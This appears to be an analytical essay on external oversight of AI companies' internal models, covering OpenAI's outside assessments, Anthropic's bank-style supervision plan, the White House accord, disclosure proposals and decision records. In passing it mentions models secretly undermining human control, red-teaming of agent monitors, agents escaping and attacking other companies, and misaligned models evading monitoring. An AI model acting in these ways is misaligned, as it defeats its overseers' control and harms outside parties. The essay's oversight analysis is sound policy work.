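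| Assessor | What it examines | Time and staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Findings, once OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
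| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Findings, but not results for models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's work is closest to checking a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds one of these claims false, it will undermine an argument that OpenAI may rely on when it approves a model.

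thezvi sets out Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something that an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. In its own announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

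These terms are better than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, and that OpenAI accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

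### How far this falls short of the pledge

The new arrangements still give outside assessors less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

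Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. An assessor who can't read the messages could easily miss an objection that someone raised in a group chat and then dropped. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope, as it acknowledged in a footnote. METR can set its own priorities within that scope.

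OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

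OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in secrecy. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take valuable information to their rivals. Someone with an employee's access could also do a lot of damage. But bank supervisors and auditors also handle secrets, and a company can enforce a confidentiality agreement without choosing whom the assessor interviews.

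The most important limit for internal approval, identified by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might find misbehaviour in a training run without learning who approved the run or what they knew. Transluce may come closest to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that would cover how test results influence release decisions.

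Goodfire's independence is another concern. Its work sounds much like an ordinary contract to help OpenAI improve its models, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. A firm that helps its client fix a problem can still report it honestly, but readers should not treat the firm as an auditor.

### Anthropic's plan and the White House accord

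Anthropic promised permanent access, which goes beyond the pilots at OpenAI. By October 2026 it had said it would model the arrangement on bank supervision. It had already allowed some shorter outside investigations. In one, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that Anthropic's plan leaves out what makes bank supervision effective. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor over a disagreement. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend.

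Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund for supervisors. A supervisor could halt a short list of actions: training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, releasing one above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. Companies could grant this power by contract, without waiting for a law. American banks did something similar before the country had a central bank, when the New York clearing house examined its members and could expel them.

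Formal powers may not be enough, because a supervisor may hesitate to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who could halt a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would face similar pressure to wait for better evidence.

The White House accord is less demanding. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of meeting this commitment, which thezvi finds plausible. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

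A planned industry standards body could help by defining what assessors must be allowed to see, so that they don't each have to negotiate access. But if the companies write the standards, they may adopt only what the least willing member will accept. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal centre to do part of this work by setting minimum requirements for reporting how much research, review and decision-making each company has handed to AI agents. Companies now measure this in their own ways.

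### Publishing more about internal models

Outsiders often hear about problems with internal models late. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that companies have disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents even when unsure how much they mattered. This promise should help outsiders after something goes wrong, but it gives them little information about how internal models are normally used.

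Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular reports on the models that companies use for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or testing other models. They include models that are also available to the public, since a company may give its own copy far more access. Reports would cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs them. If a company could answer only four questions, Charnock and colleagues would choose these:

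- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful for judging whether human approval still means much. If the share fell from 60 per cent to 5 per cent in a year, outsiders would know that people were checking far less of how the next model was made, even if the company's framework had not changed.

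Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A change could count as significant if it invalidates the company's previous safety case. This test is clearer than asking whether a change is material, but the company would still decide whether its own safety case had been invalidated.

The main objection is confidentiality. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. A company that reveals how much computing power it devotes to automated research may prompt its rivals to spend more. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could usefully answer most of the four questions in a summary. For example, it could disclose that experts review 5 per cent of changes without revealing to an attacker which ones they review.

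A company may avoid looking for problems because it would have to report them, which is harder to guard against. Asking which behaviours it monitors helps a little, because a short list would raise questions. The reports are also difficult to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since false statements would leave a written record. That seems optimistic for companies competing for investors and customers, but California's lawsuit shows how a state can use such a record later. Giving outsiders access would make the reports more reliable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

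### A record of each decision

The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues suggest would not necessarily show who approved an internal deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would fill that gap by requiring the company to record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also state what the challengers said, whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision, and eventually what happened.

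An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker and showed whether anyone had objected. It would leave out the objectors' names, so a junior employee could disagree with less fear of punishment. If a warning the decision-maker had overruled later proved right, the public would know who had overruled it.

The records would need to cover decisions about tests as well as releases. When OpenAI's security responders advised in June 2026 that the cyber evaluations did not have to stop, it was unclear who had the authority to decide. A record would have required someone to sign off on continuing the test, and that person might have asked more questions first.

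Keeping these records need not be expensive. If a new model involved 300 such decisions and each record took two hours, the company would spend 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time, which costs very little compared with training the model. But if the company required a record for thousands of routine choices, staff would soon copy the text from one record to the next.

A company could also complete every record without changing any decision. Staff might, for example, log an objection after the decision-maker had told customers the launch date. To make this easier to spot, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions they recorded and how many of those were challenged, changed as a result or stopped. Suppose two companies each record 200 decisions and stop none. At the first, reviewers challenge 40 decisions and change 15, while at the second they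 challenge two and change none. The first company's reviewers appear to have more influence, although the second company may simply have made better proposals. Companies could also inflate these figures with trivial objections once outsiders start to compare them, so someone independent would need to read a sample of the records.

Lawyers may be the strongest opponents of this idea. A document showing that an executive overruled a warning would help anyone suing the company, so staff might raise serious doubts only in conversation, or executives might approve only the safest projects. To address this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge decisions by whether they were reasonable given the evidence at the time, not by how they turned out. An executive who had answered a warning in writing would then be in a better position than one who had ignored it. Courts and regulators would have to apply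 the same standard and treat a missing record more severely than a record of an honest mistake.
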